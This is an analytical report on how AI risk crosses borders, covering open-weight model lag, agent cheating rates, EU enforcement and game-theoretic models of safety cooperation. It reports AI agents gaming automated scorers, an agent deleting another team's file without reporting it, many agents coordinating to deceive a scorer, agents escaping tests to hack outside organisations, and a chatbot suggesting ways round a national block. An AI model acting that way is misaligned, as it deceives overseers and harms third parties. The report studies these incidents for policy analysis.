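| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

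The estimates range from two to seven months and depend on the test as much as on the model. Early impressions can also overstate a new model's ability. Axios reported excitement over GLM-5.2's ability to match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as an agent, but two weeks later CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old when GLM-5.2 came out.

A dangerous ability that only American or Chinese companies have today will probably be available to anyone with suitable computers within about half a year. This has already happened once with hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic considered its Mythos Preview model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations. In July AISI warned that it could not predict from its measurements whether open models would make the same jump. By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3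 could also build complete attacks without human help. In December AISI rated Kimi K3.1 Pro as equal to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, although neither model completed the hardest test network.

The lag gives defenders time to prepare. According to Fasano and colleagues, the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview used that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But finding a vulnerability doesn't protect anyone until the people who run the software install a repair. If a country's hospitals need eight months to install repairs, they finish just in time with an eight-month lag, the midpoint of AISI's range for most of 2025. With a lag of five and a half months, the midpoint for July 2026, they are exposed for two and a half months to anyone who downloads an open model.

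Not everyone can use an open model on the day it comes out, because the largest ones need expensive hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. The lag is longer when counted from a frontier model's creation instead of its release, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes. Frontier companies, and any government they inform, could use that extra time to prepare, while countries that haven't heard of the new ability can't.

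The lag could also grow if the companies behind the best open models stopped publishing them. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only by remote access, although Alibaba published the weights of a smaller model from the same family. So the protection other countries get from the lag depends partly on the business decisions of a few Chinese companies.

### How much safety practice differs

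The danger a model brings to another country depends on how well its developer made it behave. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat, for example by fooling the automatic scoring instead of doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

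Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

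Cheating on a test can have consequences outside it. Faisal reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the scorer in the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

American companies had both the best and the worst results. 何 (2026), in *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下*, lists the developers with double-digit cheating rates as Nvidia, xAI and Google from the United States and Z.ai and Moonshot from China. So a receiving state can't judge a model by its country of origin. It can't judge by the developer either, since the rates for Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which tracks risk scores over a year, shows a similar mixture. Scores for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low, while xAI's Grok's score for loss of control rose sharply.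 Scores for the Chinese families DeepSeek and Qwen fell after early spikes in hacking and in biological and chemical risks.

The order of models in Gray Swan's ranking is less reliable than the spread between them. The error range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The ranking also changes completely when Gray Swan tests whether agents resist hidden instructions that an attacker has planted in material they read. Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test, so a government that banned the models that cheat most could end up with agents that are easier to hijack.

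Moonshot is the clearest example of a developer outside the leading state giving up capability for safety. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth.

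This kind of precaution suits open weights because users can often undo a model's training to refuse, but teaching it a skill it never learned takes data, computing and expertise. Most of the people the precaution protects live outside China. But it didn't keep the model from being dangerous, since AISI found this same Kimi model level with Claude Mythos 5. Without the removal, the model might have been even more capable.

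### Whether strict rules drive developers abroad

A common objection to national safety rules is that developers will move to countries with lax ones. Suppose a state's rules cost a developer $200 million a year. If moving abroad would cost less, the developer has a reason to leave. If it does, the strict state loses the developer but is still exposed to its model, which now comes from a country with weaker rules. Other governments may relax their own rules to attract or keep developers.

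Relocations of this kind are hard to find among frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both remain in San Francisco, although California has its own frontier AI law. This is weak evidence, because the law requires fairly little of them. Threats are easier to find. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from European customers, citing unpredictable regulation. Neither company moved its development, and Meta was already developing its models largely outside the EU.

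Access to a large market, however, gives developers a reason to comply. A developer can't escape a rule by moving if the rule applies to everyone who sells in the market, as the EU's AI Act does. If the developer in the example earns $20 billion a year, a quarter of it in the regulated market, it would have to give up $5 billion in revenue to avoid $200 million in costs. A threat to leave is more credible from a company that sells little there, or that releases its weights for free and so has few sales to lose.

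Some AI development has moved abroad because of export controls rather than safety rules. Chinese companies rent computers in other countries partly because American controls keep them from buying the best chips. Access to chips can decide whether a company can train a leading model at all, so it is a much stronger motive for moving than the cost of a few safety tests.

Customers can switch to foreign models more easily than developers can move abroad. Hugging Face, for example, switched from American models to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, for its investigation because of a difference in safeguards. A strict state's rules could therefore cover a shrinking share of the AI its residents use, even if all of its developers stay.

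### The dispute over open weights

In a report of November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives called American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they found that companies such as Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were adopting the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

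These proposals address the danger that the United States comes to depend on Chinese technology, or that a Chinese developer has hidden something harmful in a model. They do much less to prevent misuse. A criminal can download Kimi K3.1 Pro whether or not Airbnb uses it, and a strong American open model couldn't be recalled either. If American companies published better open models than Chinese companies do, the lag would shrink for everyone, including attackers.

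The general security case against open weights is that their release can't be undone. A closed developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release can restrict it the same day, but an open developer can't restrict copies that others have already downloaded. Epoch AI's October 2026 research illustrates the risk. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. At that price, groups that could never train a model can afford to attack people in any country.

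The first argument for openness is the same low prices. On hacking tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and calculated a cost of $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A ministry in a poor country that wants to check its own software could run about 45 tests with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. With an open model, unlike one it accessed remotely, the ministry could also keep its data at home, adapt the model to its needs and go on using it if relations with the supplier's country broke down.

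Open models also help defenders who aren't given access to restricted ones. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to organisations it selected, while a small bank or a provincial hospital elsewhere had to wait. Fasano and colleagues criticise the release of GLM-5.3 but acknowledge that its abilities can also help people secure their systems. AISI says some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to a model's weights.

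The effect of a model's spread on security depends mainly on whether defenders can use a new ability faster than attackers can. A company with a good security team can use an open model to find its own weaknesses and fix them within days. A country with old software and few specialists may get the same model and still be worse off, because its defenders have to fix every weakness to keep out attackers who need only one. Cheap models help poorer states most if those states also have people who can act on what the models find.

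Open weights also complicate the free-rider argument, which covers only the harm that a source state causes abroad. In a hypothetical case, publishing a model brings other countries $5 billion in benefits and $3 billion in damage, so withholding it would leave them $2 billion poorer. If the damage were $8 billion, they would lose $3 billion overall from its release. The source state has no direct stake in these gains or losses, so it may publish models that hurt other countries and withhold ones that would help them.

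## How far a state can protect itself alone

Premise 2 of the free-rider argument is that no state can fully shield itself from unsafe AI elsewhere. Taken literally, this is almost impossible to dispute, because no defence is perfect, but the argument needs the stronger claim that enough harm gets through to make a state's safety depend largely on what others do. Whether it does depends on the kind of harm and the tools the state has. A government that expects disaster from abroad anyway may also see less point in being careful at home.

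### A model of careless neighbours

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland. It had entered the luggage system in Malta and reached the plane through Frankfurt and London, where nobody inspected it. Pan Am could have searched every bag its own passengers checked in and still lost the plane. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) cites this case in presenting a model where the value of one party's precautions depends on whether others take theirs.

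The model also applies to two identical states, A and B, each with an AI industry. If A takes no precautions, its industry causes a catastrophe at home with probability *p*, resulting in a loss of *L*. If B takes none, B's industry causes the same catastrophe in A with probability *q*. Precautions cost *c* and make a state's own industry harmless to both states, but they don't reduce the risk from the other state's industry.

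When B is careful, A has only its own industry to fear. Precautions then pay if *c* is less than *pL*.

When B is careless, A loses *c* + *qL* on average if it takes precautions, because the danger from B remains. If A takes none, it loses *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*. The factor (1 − *p*) is there because B's accident only adds to the damage if A has not already ruined itself. Precautions therefore pay if

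*c* + *qL* < *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*, which simplifies to *c* < *p*(1 − *q*)*L*

This limit is lower than *pL*, so A is willing to spend less on safety when its neighbour is careless. A's precautions protect it completely from this catastrophe only if the neighbour is careful too; otherwise A may pay for them and suffer the catastrophe anyway.

Suppose *L* is 100 and *p* and *q* are both 0.2. The limits are then 20 with a careful neighbour and 16 with a careless one. If precautions cost 18, the expected losses are as follows.

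| | B takes precautions | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes precautions** | A loses 18, B loses 18 | A loses 38, B loses 20 |
| **A does not** | A loses 20, B loses 38 | A loses 36, B loses 36 |

If B takes precautions, A does better by taking them too, at a cost of 18 instead of 20. If B doesn't, A does better by refusing, at a cost of 36 instead of 38. "All protect" and "none protect" are therefore both equilibria, but each state's cost is twice as high when none protect. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma in the report's first example, where each state gained by refusing no matter what the other did. Here a state will take precautions if it is assured that its neighbour will too.

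The same model also contains the prisoner's dilemma, at a higher cost of precautions.

| Cost of precautions | What each state does |
|---|---|
| Below 16 | Takes precautions whatever its neighbour does |
| 16 to 20 | Does whatever its neighbour does |
| 20 to 36 | Refuses, although both would gain if both took precautions |
| Above 36 | Refuses, and both are better off for it |

If the danger from abroad rises to *q* = 0.6, the lower limit falls from 16 to 8. At a cost of 18, both outcomes are still equilibria, but two careless states now lose 68 each instead of 36. Cooperation is therefore more valuable when states are more exposed to each other, but each state is less willing to cooperate first.

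The number of careless neighbours also matters, especially when one accident can strike everybody. A bomb destroys one plane, but a computer virus can damage every machine on a network. For the virus, Kunreuther and Heal show that the limit shrinks with each careless neighbour. With the same *p*, *q* and *L*, it is 16 with one careless neighbour, about 8 with four and less than 3 with nine. For the bomb, it stays just above 16 however many airlines there are, because each added airline also adds planes the bomb could end up on. A dangerous model that anyone can download resembles the virus, while a team of hackers that attacks one victim at a time is closer to the bomb.

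### How one state can tip the others

When each state does what its neighbours do, a change by one can lead the others to change too. Suppose a third state, C, has a large and careless industry that would cause a catastrophe in each of A and B with probability 0.5. A and B would each cause one in the other with a probability of only 0.1. A and B each still face a 0.2 risk from their own industry, *L* is still 100, and precautions cost each of them 15.

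While all three states are careless, A would spend at most 9 on precautions (20 × 0.5 × 0.9), which is less than they cost, so it takes none. If B reformed, A's limit would rise only to 10, which is still too low. If C reformed instead, A's limit would rise to 18 and A would take precautions, as would B for the same reason. Neither A nor B could get the other two to take precautions by reforming first.

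The change can also come in steps. If B's precautions cost 19 instead of 15, C's reform doesn't persuade B, but it still persuades A. With C and A both careful, B's limit rises to 20 and B follows. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, call such a sequence a cascade. In their example of tipping, two airlines face security costs of 85. They would pay no more than 71.25 while the most dangerous airline has no security, but up to 90 once it has security.

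Heal and Kunreuther conclude that persuading a few key players may substitute for persuading everyone. The United States and China are the obvious candidates, since they build nearly all frontier AI. But tipping works only on states that would take precautions if their neighbours did. If precautions cost A 25, more than the 20 its own industry puts at risk, A refuses even when B and C both take them.

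### When a catastrophe can happen only once

Kunreuther and Heal assume that several failures do no more damage than one, as the title *You Only Die Once* suggests. Their result depends on this assumption. A careless neighbour weakens A's reason to be careful only because that neighbour might cause the catastrophe A is trying to avoid.

If harms add up instead, the effect disappears. With a careless neighbour, A then loses *c* + *qL* with precautions and *pL* + *qL* without them. Both totals include *qL*, so precautions are worthwhile whenever *c* is below *pL*, whatever the neighbour does. In the example, A gives up 18 to prevent an expected loss of 20. B's carelessness still adds another 20 to A's expected loss, so A still depends on B, but it doesn't change whether A should take precautions.

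For many harms, a second catastrophe does some further damage, but less than the first. If it does half as much, A's limit with a careless neighbour is 18, midway between 16 and 20. A second catastrophe may also do more damage than the first, for instance because the hospitals are already full. If it does twice as much, the limit rises to 24, and a careless neighbour gives A more reason to be careful.

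With most documented AI harms, each new incident adds to the total damage. If hackers break into a hundred companies, each company suffers its own loss, and a woman whose picture someone has abused is no better off because others have suffered the same thing. Secrets are a partial exception, since stealing a database that is already public does little further damage. A permanent loss of control over advanced AI is the clearest case of a catastrophe that happens only once, and a very severe pandemic comes close.

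Even for those, the effect is small unless the danger from abroad is large. If *q* is 1 percent, a careless neighbour lowers A's limit only from 20 to 19.8. In the earlier pandemic example, unsafe AI added 0.05 percentage points to the yearly risk, which would make almost no difference to anyone's choice. The model matters most for a government that thinks foreign AI will probably bring ruin whatever the government does. Such a government might reason that its own restraint gains nothing because others will build the dangerous system anyway. A long horizon strengthens this reasoning, because a yearly risk of 5 percent adds up to about 40 percent over ten years.

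The precautions discussed so far have all been at the source. Unlike those, a shield against harm from outside is worth more when other states are careless, provided it works. Kunreuther and Heal show this with vaccination. If a vaccine protects completely, a person has the most reason to take it when others don't. In the two-state example, if A has made its own industry safe, a perfect shield against B is worth 20 to A while B is careless and nothing if B is careful.

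### Blocking a foreign service

A state's bluntest tool is to block a foreign service. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok over its sexualised images (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). Malaysia's regulator acted on January 11 and also appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings.

The blocks were easy to get around. A virtual private network (VPN) hides a user's location from the service by sending their traffic through another country. Grok's own account on X apologised for the inconvenience and suggested that a VPN "might help bypass the restriction", according to Fortune's *Indonesia Malaysia temporarily block Grok* (2026).

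A block that some users can evade can still prevent a good deal of harm, because many people who would make a degrading picture of a colleague on a whim won't install new software to do it. But the block works only on users inside the country. It doesn't stop a man in another country from making a picture of an Indonesian woman and posting it where her friends can see it. It also doesn't affect anyone who runs an image model on a private computer, and ordinary users lose the service for harmless purposes too.

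Malaysia and Indonesia also used the blocks to bargain. Malaysia restored access after nearly two weeks. Indonesia followed on February 1, after X described several layers of measures against misuse, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). X had made a written commitment, which a senior ministry official called "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process", according to the regional news site APSN (2026).

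It is hard to tell how much of this the two countries achieved themselves. xAI had limited image generation to paying subscribers two days before Malaysia's block. India had given the company 72 hours to make changes and report on them, and Britain's technology secretary had condemned the images. A small country might have achieved much less if nobody else had been criticising the company.

No block would have prevented OpenAI's agents from entering Australian government websites. They could enter without anyone in Australia using an OpenAI product. A government could refuse connections from a company's known addresses, but an agent or a criminal can attack from a rented or hijacked computer anywhere, including inside the country.

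### Law backed by a large market

The European Union has a stronger tool in its AI Act, which can make foreign companies change what they do at home. The Act applies to any company that offers general-purpose models in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the makers of the most advanced models have to deal with risks of large-scale harm, including biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

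The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU. A regulation in force since August 10 sets out how the Commission can get technical access to a model, appoint independent experts and conduct proceedings that may end in a fine, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains.

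The summer's accidents became the first hard case for the EU's AI rules. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Office was asking about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't escape.

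The law exempts research, testing and development, so it is disputed whether it covers these accidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, also cites an unnamed official who said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

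The official's reading would cover the cross-border cases that matter most here and exclude ordinary research. But the EU's power would then depend on proof that harm reached Europe. Euronews reported that the Hugging Face attack affected customers in the EU, though the Commission had not yet determined whether it did.

Stanciuc reported on December 6 that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. People familiar with the plans suggested another way around the exemption, treating the accidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. That would avoid the question of where the harm occurred, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers such failures.

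The fine can reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales, or $600 million for the developer in the earlier example, which has sales of $20 billion. If its managers see a one-in-five chance of the full fine, the expected loss is $120 million, which wouldn't by itself justify precautions costing $200 million a year. According to The Next Web, the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, which would put the developer's $5 billion of sales there at risk.

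Enforcement also requires staff. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 of the office's 140 staff were working on AI safety in the months before the new powers took effect. They have to check companies whose own safety researchers know the models far better than they do.

Market law can address dangers that no border control would stop, because it changes how the developer works. But it is useless against people who don't care about selling in the EU. A criminal who runs a downloaded model has no European revenue to lose, and a foreign intelligence service will not answer a request for information. Most states can't copy the EU's approach either, because leaving a small market costs a company less than redesigning its products. The EU is also an unusual example of a state acting alone, since it consists of 27 countries that have already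 agreed to act together.

### Better defences at home

Good computer security stops an attack wherever the attacker is and whichever AI model they use. Without the cooperation of other states, a state can require its hospitals and power companies to have good security.

The best evidence for the value of good security practice is the November finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that it could have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks the agency had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives the agency's reasons. The attackers were using frameworks that let AI agents run an attack, often ones that security professionals had written to test their clients' defences. These frameworks exploited old weaknesses, such as a forgotten password or an unprotected connection between programs, and were "noisy", so defenders could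 spot them fairly easily.

This finding is strong evidence against premise 2, at least for familiar kinds of attack. But it covers only the attacks that the NCSC detected, and noisy attacks are the easiest to detect. The NCSC also warned that future frameworks might be built for stealth. David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet good enough to rely on.

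Good security practice could also prevent more attacks than it does. The NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" in its annual review for leaving British organisations exposed, according to its *Cyber chief*. Finding weaknesses is no longer the hard part. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux project, whose operating system runs much of the internet, repaired more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. A country with excellent specialists can still be exposed because thousands of small offices don't install such repairs.

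The NCSC changed its tone on December 1, when it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, a simulated network with no planted flaw. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". It advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and install security patches within hours.

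The November and December statements are consistent because the first is about cheap tools that many attackers already have, while the second is about the best models, which faced no human defenders in the test. But downloadable models have been gaining the best models' abilities about half a year later, so good practice that would have been enough in November 2026 may not be enough in the summer of 2027.

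### Preparing for harm that gets through

A state can also accept that it will not prevent all harm and prepare to limit the damage. A hospital can keep copies of its records offline, practise working on paper and arrange for a neighbouring hospital to take its emergencies. In the model, this lowers *L* instead of *p* or *q*. Its great advantage is that it works against every source of harm, including ones the government has not thought of and attackers nobody can identify.

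A computer worm that spread in 2017 shows how much preparation can matter. The worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, reached more than 200,000 computer systems around the world and disrupted hospitals across England, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). It stopped only when a researcher found a switch in its code that shut it down. Microsoft had published a fix for the weakness the worm exploited about two months before the attack. Hospitals that had installed the fix were safe from this worm, whoever had written it, and those with good offline copies of their data could recover.

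Preparation is the most serious alternative to cooperation between states, but the two can interfere with each other. In the two-state example, two careless states each have an expected loss of 36. Suppose each can spend 8 on preparations that halve the damage from a catastrophe, from 100 to 50. Each state's expected loss from a catastrophe then falls from 36 to 18, and its total expected loss, including the 8 spent, is 26. Each can make this improvement without the other's agreement.

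It is still worse than the 18 that each would lose if both took precautions at the source. Once a state has prepared, its own industry puts only 10 at risk at home instead of 20, so it will no longer accept a loss of 18 to make that industry safe, even if its neighbour is careful. The preparations have therefore removed the better equilibrium, in which both states take precautions. Kunreuther and Heal describe the same danger with insurance. If the insurer can't tell who is careless, insured parties may stop protecting themselves, and the outcome in which everybody invests in safety may disappear.

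This drawback applies only to states that are themselves a source of danger. A country with no frontier AI industry endangers nobody by preparing, so for that country the 8 is well spent.

### Whose tools the defenders use

The best tools for defending a state's own networks may belong to someone else. Anthropic says its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Under Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations that it did not name. According to Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, the US government and Britain's AISI also had access.

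Others got less access, or got it later. Anthropic offered the EU access after talks, and reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system. OpenAI, which had made a similar limited release of GPT-5.5-Cyber, decided to give the European Commission access. When Chatham House published its comment on June 3, most governments and central banks had access to neither model.

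Countries without access still benefited somewhat. When a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in a widely used browser and the maker fixes it, a ministry in Nairobi gets the fix too. But nobody in the project is likely to look for flaws in the tax software that a local contractor wrote for that ministry. To find those, the ministry needs a capable model of its own. If it waits for an open-weight one, criminals get the same model on the same day, so the ministry doesn't get the head start that made early access valuable.

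Chatham House sees two options for middle powers, states with some influence but no frontier AI of their own. They can align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in exchange for access, or they can coordinate with each other. Chatham House prefers coordination because siding with either power doesn't guarantee access to the newest models in a crisis. It proposes building on an existing network that includes the EU, Britain, Kenya and Japan. The network would have shared threat warnings, cross-border rapid-response teams, and private crisis channels based in neutral places such as Switzerland or Singapore.

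Rapid-response teams would clearly help a country with few specialists, but it is less clear that coordination would get anyone access to a restricted model. Chatham House argues that a bloc of countries has bargaining power because AI companies want foreign customers' trust and a stable world to sell in. That may be true, but the EU got access because it had a market of 450 million people and a law about to take effect, and few other groups of countries could offer as much. Chatham House also doubts that law would solve the problem for other countries, which it says "cannot pre-emptively regulate themselves out of an AI cyber crisis".

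Dependence on foreign tools can be a problem for strong countries too. Hugging Face, an American company, turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 when safeguards on American models blocked its investigation. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for defenders, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI details how its models went rogue, attacked Hugging Face*. Victims need such access within hours of an attack, so being admitted afterwards helps them only against later attacks.

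Open weights make this dependence less fragile, because a developer can't withdraw a model that a defender has already downloaded. A state that wants reliable defences could therefore keep a good open model running on its own computers, even if it normally uses a better closed model. It would still depend on foreign developers for the next version.

### Which harms a state can keep out

Most of the kinds of harm that a state can largely keep out have already happened, while those it can do least about have the least evidence behind them. The grades below are rough judgments for a state with a competent government and money to spend. A poor country with old software would do worse on nearly every line.

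| Harm | What the state can do alone | How much it can keep out | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive images that residents make with a foreign service | Block the service, prosecute offenders | Most | Users with VPNs or their own models, and images made abroad |
| Familiar cyberattacks that AI makes faster | Require ordinary good security | Nearly all, if organisations comply | Attacks on those that don't |
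| Break-ins by foreign companies' agents during tests | Good security and close monitoring | Much | Break-ins that nobody notices |
| Attacks with the newest models | Expose less, repair within hours, prepare to recover | Some | Attacks that come before the defenders have equally good tools |
| An engineered pandemic | Close the borders for a time, prepare hospitals and vaccines | Little | The disease itself, sooner or later |
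| Loss of control over advanced AI | Disconnect vital systems | Very little | Almost everything else |

Market law could improve several of these results, but only for the EU and perhaps a few other large markets.

Premise 2 is nearly right for pandemics. New Zealand closed its borders in March 2020 and kept Covid-19 largely out until August 2021. By then it was vaccinating its people, so the delay saved many lives. But it is a remote island country, it gave up most travel for well over a year, and its vaccine came from abroad. A state with long land borders could not have done the same. Closed borders would also not protect a country from an engineered disease released inside it.

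How far a state can protect itself from loss of control depends on how capable the AI systems are. Hugging Face recovered from the attack by OpenAI's agents, so an ordinary company could deal with the weak form of the problem. The EU took it seriously enough to convene a special meeting of its scientific advisers on loss-of-control incidents on October 9, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. In the strong form, nobody can regain control. A state could disconnect its power stations and waterworks from the internet in advance, but its banks, ports and suppliers would still depend on a world that had lost control of its AI systems. The once-only model fits best here, and a state's own care protects it least if its neighbours are careless.

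## Which kind of public good AI safety is

A state can block only part of the harm that starts abroad, so its safety depends partly on work that other states do or neglect. Ho and colleagues call AI safety a public good and warn that it may be underfunded by default. Grey and Segerie likewise expect free-riding to make the world invest less in safety than it would want.

AI safety covers many tasks, and states' efforts combine differently in each, though these warnings treat it as a single good. When ten states look for a way to keep AI systems under control, one success may serve them all, so a state that does nothing can free-ride on the others. But if all ten hold copies of the same dangerous model, one theft undoes the work of the other nine, and a state that fails to guard its copy ruins the result for everyone, including itself.

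### Five ways in which efforts combine

The economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed three types of public good in 1983. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) illustrates them with a walled city. If the strength of a single wall depends on the combined work of all its builders, the city's defence is a total-effort good. If the wall is uneven and attackers climb over at the lowest point, the defence is a weakest-link good, and whoever contributes least sets its level. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the defence is a best-shot good, and whoever contributes most sets its level.

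Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international cooperation, applied the three types to states in a chapter of *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), from the International Task Force on Global Public Goods. His book *Why Cooperate?* also lists mutual-restraint goods, which exist only while all relevant parties refrain from doing something, and coordination goods, which exist when everyone does the same thing.

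| Type | What sets the level | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of all contributions | Limiting climate change |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Eradicating a disease |
| Best shot | The largest contribution | Discovering a vaccine |
| Mutual restraint | Whether every relevant party refrains | Not using nuclear weapons |
| Coordination | Whether everyone does the same thing | Pilots and air traffic controllers sharing a language |

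The number of countries that have to take part varies greatly from one public good to another. Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, points out that Monaco emits too little greenhouse gas to affect the climate, but that polio would not be eradicated if it survived only in Monaco.

Polio also shows that one problem can involve two types of public good. An American charity paid for the research behind both polio vaccines, and the whole world uses them. One country was enough to develop the vaccines, but eradication requires every country to get rid of the disease.

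Countries can fail to provide a weakest-link good even when its benefits far exceed its cost. According to Barrett, the eradication of smallpox saves the world about $1.35 billion a year. The United States alone saves about $150 million a year, more than the $98 million in total international assistance that the campaign received over roughly a decade. Yet the campaign nearly failed, because some poor countries couldn't eliminate the disease without help and rich countries gave little beyond what the World Health Organization required of them.

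### Who does the work when states differ

Varian devised his model for teams of programmers who keep a computer system running, but it can also describe states. Each party chooses how much effort to make. More effort raises the probability that the system works, though each further unit adds less than the one before. A party's payoff is that probability times the value it puts on a working system, minus the cost of its own effort.

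The result depends on each party's benefit-cost ratio, the value it puts on a working system divided by its cost per unit of effort. Varian shows that if the system depends on total effort, the party with the highest ratio does all the work and the others free-ride. If the system depends on its weakest link, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level of effort for everyone.

Suppose an effort of *x* makes the world safe with probability 1 − exp(−*x*). One unit of effort gives a 63 percent chance of safety, two give 86 percent and three give 95 percent. Each unit of effort costs either state 10. State A values safety at 100 and state B values it at 20.

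A state stops adding effort when a little more would cost as much as the expected benefit it adds. Extra effort raises the probability of safety at the rate exp(−*x*), so A, working alone, stops where 100 × exp(−*x*) = 10. That gives *x* = ln 10, or 2.30 units, and a 90 percent probability of safety. B, working alone, stops where 20 × exp(−*x*) = 10, at 0.69 units and a 50 percent probability of safety.

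With total effort, A supplies its 2.30 units. Effort from B would then benefit B at a rate of only 2 per unit (20 × 0.1) and cost it 10 per unit, so B supplies nothing. A best shot gives the same result, because B's effort would make no difference unless it exceeded A's.

When safety depends on the weakest link, any effort a state makes beyond the other's is wasted. B won't go above 0.69, so A stops there too. The table compares these outcomes with what a planner who counted both states' benefits and costs would choose.

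| | A's effort | B's effort | Safety | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort or best shot | 2.30 | 0 | 90% | 2.48 in total, for 92% |
| Weakest link (best equilibrium) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 1.79 each, for 83% |

The problem in the first row is free-riding. B gets 90 percent safety without contributing, and A ignores what safety is worth to B. This is unfair to A, but it lowers safety by less than two percentage points, because A has most of the total stake and takes all of its own stake into account. Free-riding does far more damage when the stakes are spread out. If six states each valued safety at 20, the total stake would still be 120, but together they would supply only 0.69 units, which gives 50 percent safety instead of the 92 percent the planner would choose.

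In the second row nobody free-rides, since B makes exactly as much effort as A. The problem is that B cares too little, and A's willingness to do more doesn't help. B's reluctance is reasonable from its own point of view. It gains 3 in the equilibrium, but at the planner's 1.79 units it would end up about 1 worse off than with no safety at all. A would gain 65 at the planner's level instead of 43, so it could compensate B several times over and still be better off.

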